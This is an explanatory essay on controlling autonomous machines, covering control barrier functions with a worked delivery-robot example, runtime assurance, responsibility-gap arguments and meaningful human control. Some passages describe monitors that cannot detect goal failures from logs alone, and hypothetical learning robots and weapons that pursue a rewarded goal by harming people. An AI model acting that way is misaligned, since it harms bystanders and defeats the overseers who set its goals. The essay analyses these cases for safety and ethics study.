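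The monitor has to look ahead. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet from the smaller set in which the machine can still avoid an accident. The backup has to act before the machine leaves that smaller set.

A built-in limit also mustn't act too often, or its users may disable it. The designers of the F-16 system ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Preventing collisions was the system's purpose, but one pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

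### Keeping *h* at or above zero

A control barrier function puts a limit of this kind into a formula. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the method. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that depends on the machine's state, such as its position and speed. The machine is in its safe set when *h* is zero or more. They then require that

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

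where *α* is a positive number in the simplest version. When *h* is large, the machine may use it up quickly. As *h* approaches zero, the machine has to use it up more and more slowly, and at zero *h* may not fall at all. A machine that starts with *h* above zero and always obeys the rule therefore never gets below zero. Some earlier methods didn't let *h* fall anywhere, which was stricter than necessary. A delivery robot under such a rule could hardly approach a parked van at all.

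For a robot driving straight towards a van, a suitable choice is

h = distance − v² ÷ 2a − margin

where *v* is its speed and *a* is how hard it can brake. The middle term is its braking distance. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and should stop with half a metre to spare. Its braking distance is 2.25 ÷ 4, or about 0.56 metres.

At two metres from the van, *h* is 2 − 0.56 − 0.5, or about 0.94 metres. If the robot keeps its speed, *h* falls by 1.5 metres per second. The rule allows this if *α* is at least 1.6 per second, so with an *α* of 2 the robot may continue. At one metre, *h* is about −0.06, so the robot can no longer stop outside the margin and must brake as hard as it can. It stops about 0.44 metres from the van, 6 centimetres inside the margin.

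The table gives the minimum braking the rule requires at each distance, with an *α* of 2, if the robot is still moving at 1.5 metres per second.

| Distance to the van | *h* | Least braking required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m | 0.94 m | None |
| 1.5 m | 0.44 m | 0.83 m/s² |
| 1.06 m | 0 | 2 m/s², the robot's maximum |
| 1 m | −0.06 m | 2.17 m/s², more than the robot can manage |

A simple switch would do nothing until 1.06 metres and then brake hard, whereas the barrier rule starts to slow the robot at about 1.8 metres. At each moment, the software chooses the permitted command closest to the main controller's command.

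The robot's goals and built-in limits work without anyone watching it. The engineers who chose the half-metre margin decided in advance how much room the robot should leave around every parked van, and it applies that decision faster than a supervisor could. If this counts as control, it belongs to those engineers, who may have left the company years ago.

### When the sensors or the model are wrong

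The proof applies to a mathematical model of the robot. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantees no longer hold when the real machine differs significantly from its model.

Suppose wet leaves halve the robot's braking to 1 metre per second squared. Its real braking distance from 1.5 metres per second rises to about 1.13 metres, but a simple switch still brakes only when the van is 1.06 metres away. The robot uses up the whole margin and bumps the van at about 0.35 metres per second. The calculated *h* drops below zero on the way, but by then the brakes are fully on and the software can do nothing more. The barrier rule with an *α* of 2 starts braking earlier, so it would stop the robot before it reached the van, but still inside the half-metre margin.

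The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays where it is. If the obstacle is not the van but a child running towards the robot at 2 metres per second, the formula still allows the robot to continue when the child is two metres away. Even if the robot then brakes fully at once, it needs 0.75 seconds and 0.56 metres to stop. The child covers 1.5 metres in that time, so they collide.

Engineers can account for moving obstacles, but then they have to predict how those obstacles will move. The safety check in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction for a short time. That assumption would help with a child who runs in a straight line, but not with one who swerves after a ball.

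All of these calculations start from a measured distance. If the software doesn't recognise an obstacle, it uses the distance to whatever lies behind the obstacle, and *h* appears safe. Prediction can fail in a similar way. Chin and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

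Adding a second computer doesn't necessarily help, because both may make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such shared faults are common in components that use machine learning, and recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A laser scanner can detect that something is there without identifying it as a child.

Small errors are less of a problem. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that, under suitable conditions, a disturbed system stays within a somewhat enlarged version of its safe set. Ames and colleagues add that the rule pushes a machine back towards the safe set if noise moves it outside. Engineers can also plan for bad brakes from the start. If they assume wet leaves every day, the robot must allow 1.63 metres for stopping instead of 1.06, so it will move very slowly along a busy pavement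 even in July. A proof can't determine how much of this slowness to accept, because that depends on how engineers weigh safety against usefulness.

### When stopping is the dangerous thing to do

A backup controller needs a safe state to bring the machine to, called a minimal risk condition. For a car or a delivery robot, this is usually a standstill, ideally out of everyone's way. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying in a safe circle, and for a spacecraft, a safe orbit.

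In the University of York article, McDermid considers reaching a minimal risk condition harder to assure than either a human override or an automatic off switch. An off switch only has to detect trouble and work in time. To reach a minimal risk condition, a machine must keep operating safely while something is already wrong with it, possibly with the AI that is driving. A ship that can't reach port may do better to stay where it is and wait for a rescue crew.

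Stopping can also be the wrong choice. A delivery robot that stops on a level crossing has nominally reached its minimal risk condition, but a train could hit it. One that stops in a narrow doorway may trap a wheelchair user behind it. The problem grows when many machines stop at once, as Waymo cars did during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, blocking junctions.

Moving out of the way can be worse still. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The driverless car hit her and stopped. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible rule for most crashes, but a person who had seen this one would have known not to follow it.

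A minimal risk condition therefore depends on where the machine is and what has just happened, and the software has to identify both correctly when it is most likely to make mistakes. The designers exercised a kind of control by choosing the rule in advance, but it did not help the woman under the car.

### Limits do not correct a bad goal

The delivery company from the previous section told its robots to minimise average delivery time, and they began cutting across the road to save forty seconds. A barrier function wouldn't necessarily have stopped them, because each robot could have kept *h* above zero for every car it detected and still caused drivers serious trouble.

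*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that runtime filters mainly check for things like collisions and road boundaries. It proposes also checking whether a command still lets the vehicle complete its mission, for example by visiting its checkpoints, avoiding restricted areas and staying within its budget. This would catch a safe detour that would drain a robot's battery before it finished, but it doesn't assess whether the mission should have been set in the first place.

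Jan Maarten Schraagen, a human-factors researcher, argues that people remain in control of autonomous weapons because they set the mission and the limits within which the weapons select targets. In *Bounded Autonomy*, he even sees only a superficial difference between a guided missile and a loitering munition, which searches an area for targets of a given type, because people program the target parameters of both.

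Schraagen is right that many people make decisions before such a weapon is launched. But his own example of ship defences, such as the Phalanx, shows how little those decisions can determine what a weapon hits. Operators set limits on the speed and angle of approach, and even when those limits work as intended, the gun will also destroy a friendly aircraft that falls within them. With a loitering munition, there is more time for the situation to change after people have set the parameters, and Schraagen notes that broad classes of target increase the risk of mistakes.

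If the limits can't correct a goal that has gone wrong, people have to, and they first need to find out about the problem. The machine's own records may not be enough for this. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs can leave identical records, but the machine kept to its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the records can judge both correctly. Adding more monitors that read the same records doesn't help. For example, a robot's log may contain the entry "arrived at destination, lid opened, groceries removed" whether the customer or a thief took the groceries, so someone has to ring the customer to find out.

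Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between constraining the parts of a system and leaving them enough variety to do their job. If the company forbids its robots to enter the road, they no longer annoy drivers, but a van parked across the pavement stops every delivery on the street. The company can then relax the rule, send a worker or accept late groceries. It is in control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, if it can make that choice and carry it out.

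### Can outsiders only disturb a complex system?

Some systems theorists think this picture is mistaken. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and argue that a complex system, such as a political system, keeps reproducing itself by its own rules. Outsiders can "perturb" the system but not command it, because its own logic determines how it responds. Watson and Brezovec call control a collapsing "fantasy" and recommend "attunement", which means learning how a system works and intervening in ways that fit its logic.

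Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks a lot like what they call control. Someone who observes how a system behaves, changes the conditions around it and reliably gets the result they want controls that result, even if they never issue an order. The delivery company does this with its truck drivers when it offers them a bonus. Without the word "control" for such cases, people would have no easy way to distinguish a company that can get its parcels delivered from one that can't.

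On this view, people still control a robot that chooses its own actions, because they set its goals and build in its limits. Many engineers would say this seems right as far as it goes, since a robot's brakes don't make decisions of their own.

 

The objection is stronger for robots on the street. Suppose some children discover that a delivery robot always stops for them, and they start standing in front of it every afternoon for fun. The robot keeps *h* above zero each time and nobody gets hurt. But nobody planned for the game, and a new rule about when to stop may only lead the children to invent another one. The company can still talk to the school, change the route or deliver after dark, but only after it finds out about the game.

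## The view that no one can fairly be blamed for what the robot does

Suppose the delivery robot's software keeps adjusting itself to save time. Children hold the robot up every afternoon, and it learns that they get out of the way if it edges towards them. It never comes closer than its half-metre margin, but one afternoon it edges towards a girl, who steps backwards off the kerb and breaks her ankle.

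Nobody told the robot to do this. The engineers tested the software before the game existed, the manager had never heard of the game, and the shop assistant only typed in an address. The girl's parents want to know whose fault it is, and some philosophers would tell them that it may be nobody's. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
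2. Nobody controls or can foresee the particular acts of a machine that learns as it works.
3. The machine itself can't deserve blame.
4. So for some of the harm such machines do, nobody deserves blame.

A lot of harm is nobody's fault. If a branch falls on a passer-by, for example, there is no responsibility gap, because blame doesn't seem called for. Defenders of the argument therefore also have to explain why the girl's accident is different.

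### Matthias on machines that learn

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the everyday rule that the user is responsible for a machine as long as it works as specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The user can learn what a thing will do from its operating manual, even an unwritten one like the candle's. That knowledge gives him control, which makes him responsible.

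Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias describes software that runs the lifts in an office tower using reinforcement learning, which means it tries out different ways of moving them and keeps whatever shortens waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that the software will approach the best possible behaviour in the long run, but nobody could have predicted this particular wait.

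An ordinary defective product departs from its design, but the lift software worked as designed. It learned by trial and error, and its makers couldn't remove all the errors without also removing the learning. Matthias imagines the same thing happening with a robot dog that learns galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child.

Matthias thinks programmers lose control gradually. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every line, whereas someone who trains a neural network can test how it responds to examples but can't directly inspect what it has learned. If the network goes on learning after its release, those tests cover only an earlier version. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

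The argument is strongest for robots that keep learning after they are deployed. A company that trains its software in advance and then freezes it can at least test the exact version it releases. Matthias also accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for a loss and society bears it, as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover because of a sandstorm and the radio delay. He seems to worry about learning machines mainly because they will make such cases much more common, and because people won't accept this outcome when the victim is a child.

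He later looked for ways to close the gap. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he proposed criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense. By the time The Irish Times (2023) interviewed him, he thought closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Sparrow on programmers, commanders and machines

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument but concludes that armies should not use such machines. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Perhaps its computer calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for a threat. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

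Sparrow thinks the programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares the programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after the children leave home.

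An officer who orders artillery fire knows that shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and he is responsible when they do. Sparrow accepts that the same reasoning applies to the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007, but he thinks it doesn't apply to a weapon that really chooses its own targets. Armies expect "smart" weapons to be more accurate than shells, so the weapon's autonomy can't just mean that it is inaccurate. The officer's order influences what the weapon does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish him for the weapon's choice.

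The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishing it only makes sense if it can suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. But a machine like that would be a moral person. An army that sent it into battle would have to care about its death as much as a soldier's, so it would lose the main benefit of using robots.

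He compares robots to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commander doesn't control but are too young to be responsible for them. He expects robots to stay in this position for the foreseeable future. He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would help only for a while, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link. Since he believes a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the killing, he concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

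The comparison with child soldiers also suggests an objection. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, observes that most people would probably blame the officer who gave the child a weapon. That seems right, but Sparrow could reply that the officer deserves blame for arming a child, not for the particular killings. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether it is enough to blame someone for creating the risk.

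### Danaher's retribution gap

The girl's parents may want her medical bills paid and someone punished. John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, considers payment fairly easy to arrange, because the law can make a company pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund can cover the cost. Punishment is harder, he argues, because people who suffer harm look for a culprit, robots will cause more harm as they spread, and often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment. The result is a "retribution gap" between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves.

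Danaher cites evidence that all human societies punish, that people in experiments punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they match the punishment to how blameworthy someone is. In his view, a person deserves punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent; ordinary carelessness is not enough. If two hundred engineers each contributed slightly to a fatal error, perhaps none of them deserves a punishment proportionate to a death.

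Danaher himself raises a good objection, that someone who believes in giving people exactly what they deserve may see no gap here, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. He replies that an unmet desire to punish someone can still do damage. People may find a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. He discusses a proposal to treat a robot company's senior managers like military commanders. He recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed for his troops' crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. Danaher also worries that companies might make their robots more humanlike so that people blame the robots instead.

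Most of this evidence is about how people respond to other people who break rules. It doesn't show that the girl's parents will still want someone punished if the company explains what happened, pays the bills and fixes the software.

### Four gaps in one accident

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that people use the term "responsibility gap" for at least four problems. The table applies these distinctions to the girl's accident, with some invented details.

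| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | After the accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | Gap: nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the robot would learn |
| Moral accountability | A person's duty to explain her reasons and actions to others | No gap: an engineer finds the new habit in the logs and explains it to the parents |
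| Public accountability | A public official's duty to explain decisions to a public forum | Gap: the city approved the route using a private firm's secret risk score, and can't explain it |
| Active responsibility | A duty to promote shared goals, such as preventing harm | No gap: an engineer carefully checks every Friday what the robots have learned, but this one picked up the habit on a Tuesday |

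Suppose the robot had been edging towards children for weeks, and the manager had ignored two emails about it from the school. Then there is no culpability gap, because she knew about the danger and could have changed the route. The city still can't explain its risk score. If the software is so opaque that the engineer can't explain the robot's behaviour either, there is a gap in moral accountability even though everyone knows whom to blame.

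Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point to long chains of contributors, private suppliers who keep their methods secret, and engineers who don't think preventing harm is their job. Large bureaucracies had similar problems long before they used AI.

The distinctions help show what a proposed remedy can do. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a system that records what autonomous software agents did and traces the causes of harm. The system is meant to address the culpability and public-accountability gaps. Such a record might show that the manager had read the school's emails, but if nobody did anything wrong, it would only confirm that.

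### Is it enough to have taken the risk?

The first premise is that blame requires control, but it doesn't specify when the person must have had that control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He has no control over the car when it hits the cyclist, but the chapter argues that he is still responsible because he knew about the risk, was able to weigh it up and chose to drive. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes a similar point about Sparrow's officer, who had control in the sense that he could have left the weapon switched off.

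This can't be the whole answer, because almost everything people do carries some risk. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, point out that a tourist knows he might get mugged but isn't responsible if it happens. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, gives an example closer to the robot's case. An attentive driver keeping to the speed limit kills a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. The driver chose to drive, knowing that such accidents happen, but he doesn't deserve blame.

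The driver with epilepsy is different because his risk was unusually high and he could have taken the bus. So for the delivery company, it matters whether putting this robot on this street was an unreasonable risk, and whether anyone skipped a sensible precaution. The manager can deserve blame for that decision even though she doesn't control the robot's every move. The first premise is true only if "control" includes earlier choices like hers, and on that reading it supports the conclusion much less.

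### Foreseeing the kind of accident

Nobody could have known that the robot would edge towards this girl on this afternoon, but a company can often predict how many accidents to expect without knowing when or where they will happen. Suppose its robots make 5,000 trips a day, and one trip in a million injures someone. The company should expect an injury about every 200 days.

Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because they don't guarantee that a machine won't make a mistake. That is true, but people rarely need a guarantee before they blame someone. If the company could have halved injuries by slowing the robots down outside schools, and didn't bother, not knowing which child would get hurt is a poor excuse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that users of driverless cars and autonomous weapons can foresee the kinds of accident these machines may cause,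 and that they have a duty to find out if they don't know.

The difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe a "kind" of accident. "Someone gets hurt" is always foreseeable, so under that description everyone who uses a robot could be blamed. "A girl steps off a kerb because a robot has learned to edge towards children" is so specific that hardly anyone could have foreseen it. A reasonable compromise is to ask whether the company knew enough to take a useful precaution. An engineer who rewards a robot for saving time should probably expect it to find ways to hurry people, and could test for that before release.

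Some harm will still surprise careful people, and the Cambridge chapter accepts that there may be a gap in responsibility when the consequences are unforeseeable. But once the company has investigated the girl's accident, it knows that its robots can learn to push children around, and it will have a much weaker excuse if a second child gets hurt in the same way.

### How autonomous does the robot have to be?

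Hardly anyone thinks that today's robots deserve blame, so the third premise is fairly safe for now. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* leaves open whether machines might one day feel pain, but says that feeling pain wouldn't be enough to make them responsible, since dogs feel pain and people don't hold them morally responsible for knocking over a vase. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls Sparrow's argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. If robots could deserve punishment, both this objection and the usual reasons for treating robots as equipment would fail.

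A bigger problem for the argument is that "autonomous" can mean different things. Danaher uses the word for how much a machine can do, and in how many environments, without human input. By that standard a remotely piloted drone has no autonomy, a landmine has very little, and a driverless car has much more. Sparrow's sense is more demanding and covers machines that act on reasons and goals of their own. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses a similar idea under the name "strong autonomy", and notes that how credible the gap is depends on how autonomous robots really are.

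If a delivery robot is autonomous only in Danaher's sense, it is a lot like Sparrow's artillery. It may do something its user didn't intend, but she knew it might when she sent it out. A robot that was autonomous in the stronger sense might break the link between her decision and its action, just as a grown child's choices break the link between a parent's decisions and what the child does. But Sparrow wrote that the weapons of 2007 raised no ethical questions that other long-range weapons didn't. Robots have become far more capable since then, though a robot can get much better at crossing a road without acquiring goals of its own.

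An article on the AI website AIhub warns that explaining a failure by the system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment. Someone at the delivery company decided to reward the robot for saving time, and someone else decided to let it keep learning near a school. If the company said that the robot "decided" to edge towards the girl, it would obscure both of those decisions.

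### Which gaps remain

Some philosophers deny that there is any responsibility gap, and others have recently narrowed the claim that there is one. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, notes that even the strongest defenders of that claim think the gap depends heavily on context, and that people may be able to prevent it by keeping the machine under suitable control.

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposedly new gap reduces to older problems about groups, such as the "problem of many hands". One example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship had design faults. In such a case several people are to blame, and it is hard to work out how much blame each deserves. That is different from nobody being to blame, although the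 victims' families may find it just as frustrating.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents in criminal law, where it says the lack of complete control makes it hard to blame one individual. This claim is weaker than Matthias's, since several people may still share the blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) focuses more on agents that have no human operator, for example because the owner has died or is hiding behind shell companies. A delivery robot would soon need someone to charge it, but its owner could still be very hard to find.

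Khomkhunsorn rejects the culpability gap because he thinks that indirect control is enough for blame and that some accidents are blameless. He is more worried about accountability and active responsibility. People who rely heavily on a machine may stop seeing its actions as their own, and then they neither explain the harm it causes nor try to prevent it. For example, the manager might sincerely tell the girl's parents that the robot did it, and leave the same software running the next day.

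## The view that people can stay responsible without steering

Defenders of "meaningful human control" think people can be responsible for a machine that no one steers, and they have tried to work out exactly when. The manager who tells the girl's parents that the robot did it seems to assume that she could be responsible only if she had been steering.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 demanded that humans, not computers, stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so stay morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed, but nobody had a detailed theory of what such control was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one that engineers could design for.

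Proponents of this view don't think being in the loop is enough. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack, but he has too little information and too few options to influence any of them.

### Responsibility as responsiveness to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the debate about free will. Some philosophers think people can't be responsible for an action if causes such as genes and circumstances fully explain it. Others, called compatibilists, think they can be if they had the right kind of control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), called this kind of control "guidance control" and gave two conditions for it.

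The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. Suppose an agoraphobic man sees someone in the street who needs help. He knows he should go out, but his phobia makes that extremely difficult, so his behaviour doesn't respond enough to a reason he accepts. Whether a process responds to reasons depends on how it would behave across a range of situations, not just the one that actually happens.

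The process must also be the person's own. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. People make a process their own by recognising, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for it. If a woman tosses a coin to settle an important question, she can't blame the coin for the answer, because she knew she was relying on it.

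Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that such a process can also include machines. When a company sends out a delivery robot, the robot's software is part of how the company acts, so the two conditions should apply to the people and the robot together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the adapted conditions tracking and tracing.

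### Tracking

The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose rain interrupts Roger Federer's Wimbledon final, and the channel shows the previous year's final, which he won. A woman who thinks she is watching the live match sees him reach match point, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. The match later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

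A robot that tracks children must pass the same kind of test. It would detect a child if one were in its way, and wouldn't if there were none. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but actually detected snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in snow, which it classified as a wolf.

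The machine must respond to people's reasons as well as to facts. If the town decides that robots should give way to wheelchair users, its robots should start doing so, though they don't need to understand why. The robot that edged towards the girl failed this condition because it moved to save time, and would have done so however strongly her parents or the manager objected to the risk.

The reasons may come from the machine's designers or from lawmakers, not only from its user, and they may be bad. If a commander deliberately uses a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians to carry out an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, because it does what she wants and she is clearly to blame. The conditions are meant to keep people responsible, but they don't guarantee that people behave well.

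### Tracing

A drunk driver, like the driver who knew he had epilepsy, can be responsible for a crash because of what he chose to do earlier. Philosophers call this tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to cases that involve several people and a machine. They require that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects.

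Aircraft have systems that steer them away from a collision faster than a pilot could. A pilot can't check every part of them in an emergency, but he can make sure beforehand that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips this check, responsibility for a crash may trace back to that. If he checks properly but an engineer has hidden a fault from him, responsibility may trace back to the engineer. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

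Dividing the work between people can still leave no one responsible. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a weapon's programmers know its limits very well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. Tracing requires someone who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, and no one in the example does both.

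### A hand on the wheel, and a shuttle with no driver

Suppose a woman rents a car that steers itself on motorways. A chime sounds whenever she lets go of the wheel, so she keeps one hand on it. She thinks the car will brake for anything in its lane, but at high speed its software ignores most stationary objects. A lorry has broken down ahead, and she notices too late that the car isn't slowing.

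She could have overridden the car at any moment, but she didn't really control it. She had an excellent reason to stop, and the car didn't respond to it. She would also have accepted blame for a crash, but she didn't understand the car. Its engineers understood it, but they assumed that watching for lorries was her job.

The details could change this verdict. If the rental company had explained the limitation and the driver hadn't listened, she was in a position to understand it, and her responsibility traces back to that conversation. If an engineer knew that drivers would trust the car too much and accepted that she would have to answer for it, the engineer may be the responsible one. The driver's hand being on the wheel doesn't matter much in either case.

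Suppose a driverless shuttle runs between a railway station and a hospital in its own lane. It stops for anyone who steps in front of it, keeps to the town's speed limit and lets ambulances pass. It doesn't speed up for a passenger who is late for a train. Its safety manager knows that heavy rain makes its sensors unreliable, so she withdraws it when the forecast is bad. She also knows that people will rightly hold her responsible if it hits someone. The shuttle meets both conditions, although no one is steering it.

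Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a vehicle that can't safely mix with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if the road layout keeps them apart, for example with a separate lane. Engineers can improve tracking by making the machine more capable or its surroundings simpler.

If the safety manager leaves and her successor has never heard about the shuttle's problem with rain, the shuttle is no longer under meaningful human control unless someone else knows about the problem and accepts responsibility for it. The shuttle will still drive exactly as before on the next dry day, so an inspector who examined only the vehicle would miss the change.

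### Turning the conditions into design requirements

The phrase "proper moral understanding" does not give engineers a specification to work from. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews several attempts to make the idea more practical. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed if-then rules for weapons, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon works determine what kind of human control it needs. Some weapons might need only limits on where they operate, while others would need constant supervision. Jonathan Kwik's framework focuses on the weapon's operator, and Calvert criticises it for leaving out everyone else who can influence the weapon.

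Calvert's own framework starts by listing those people, from those close to the machine, such as its user and any remote supervisor, to those further away, such as designers, trainers and regulators. For each person, an assessor asks what they know, what they can change and how they can learn to do better. The assessor then follows the chain of control from each person to the machine and looks for places that need a backup in case someone fails to act. The original theory did not require backups.

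The framework also covers improvements made after the machine is in use. If the shuttle keeps braking for plastic bags, its designers can change the software, and its staff may learn to clear the lane on windy days.

Calvert leaves the details to each field. For the shuttle, the measurements might look like this:

| Condition | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Tracking facts | How often the shuttle stops for a child-sized dummy, and how often it stops for nothing, in different light and weather |
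| Tracking people's reasons | How soon its behaviour changes after the town changes a rule |
| Understanding the system | Whether the safety manager can predict which tests it will fail |
| Understanding one's own role | Whether she knows what she would have to answer for after an accident |
| Being able to act | How long she takes to withdraw the shuttle in an unannounced drill |

Tracing is easier to assess because it concerns a limited number of people. In earlier work on automated driving, Calvert and colleagues scored how far each person involved could exercise meaningful control. Averaging a person's scores could hide the problem with the rental car. If the engineer scores ten for understanding and zero for accepting responsibility, and the driver scores the reverse, both average five, but neither meets the condition.

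It is also unclear how much understanding is enough. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the theory deliberately leaves open whether a person must know how a system usually behaves or how it works inside. For the shuttle, a cautious engineer might settle for the ability to predict its failures, because the safety manager needs that to know when to withdraw it.

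Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture, and that work on measuring meaningful human control is still under way. Tracking is hard to measure partly because it concerns situations that haven't happened yet. A shuttle that failed to stop for 1.5% of children would still have about a 5% chance of stopping for the dummy in all 200 of its tests, since 0.985^200 is roughly 0.05. And if every test took place in sunshine, the results would be weak evidence of how the shuttle behaves in fog, just as the wolf photographs were weak evidence about huskies in snow. So testers can find evidence of tracking, but they can't confirm it as easily as they can confirm attendance at a training course.

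### Whose reasons count?

A passenger wants the shuttle to hurry, people crossing its lane want it to go slowly, and the town wants it to run on time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that which people and reasons count depends on the case, and that people with different values may disagree about it. Kozlovski examines three attempts to be more specific.

Herman Veluwenkamp argues that machines should track only good reasons, not whatever motivates someone. A driverless car should therefore refuse to flatten a neighbour's flower bed for a passenger who wants revenge. This raises the question of whether it should also refuse to take a gambler to the casino with his child's college fund. Another proposal gives the car explicit moral limits. It might stay off lawns except in emergencies, for example, but ignore why a passenger wants to go somewhere.

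In the third proposal, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons from immediate intentions to long-term plans and values. For example, Lucy wants to drive her automated car herself, so it hands her the controls. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control because her wish to drive now conflicts with her longer-term aim of getting home safely.

Kozlovski thinks all three proposals overlook the deeper problem that reasons often don't single out one best action. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they aren't exactly equal. If they were, an extra £10 a year for the lawyer would settle the choice, and it obviously wouldn't. A ranking that gave every reason a number could solve this only by inventing a unit of measurement that may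 not exist.

The shuttle might face a small version of this problem when a man on crutches is hurrying towards it and a patient on board is nearly late for an appointment, since there are good reasons both to wait and to leave.

Kozlovski's objection seems less damaging to the tracking condition than he suggests. The condition requires the shuttle to respond to the relevant reasons, which it can do without finding a single best action. If waiting and leaving are both acceptable, the shuttle may do either, but it mustn't close its doors on the man's crutches. The objection is stronger against anyone who promises to calculate the right answer.

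It also makes tracing harder. Kozlovski argues that when software recommends giving an organ to one patient and not another, a doctor can't justify the choice by citing the first patient's age, since other factors may favour the second. The doctor needs to know what trade-off the designers built in. Someone could openly decide that the shuttle waits up to thirty seconds, and then defend that rule. They may not be able to prove that thirty seconds is better than forty, but people would at least know who made the decision.

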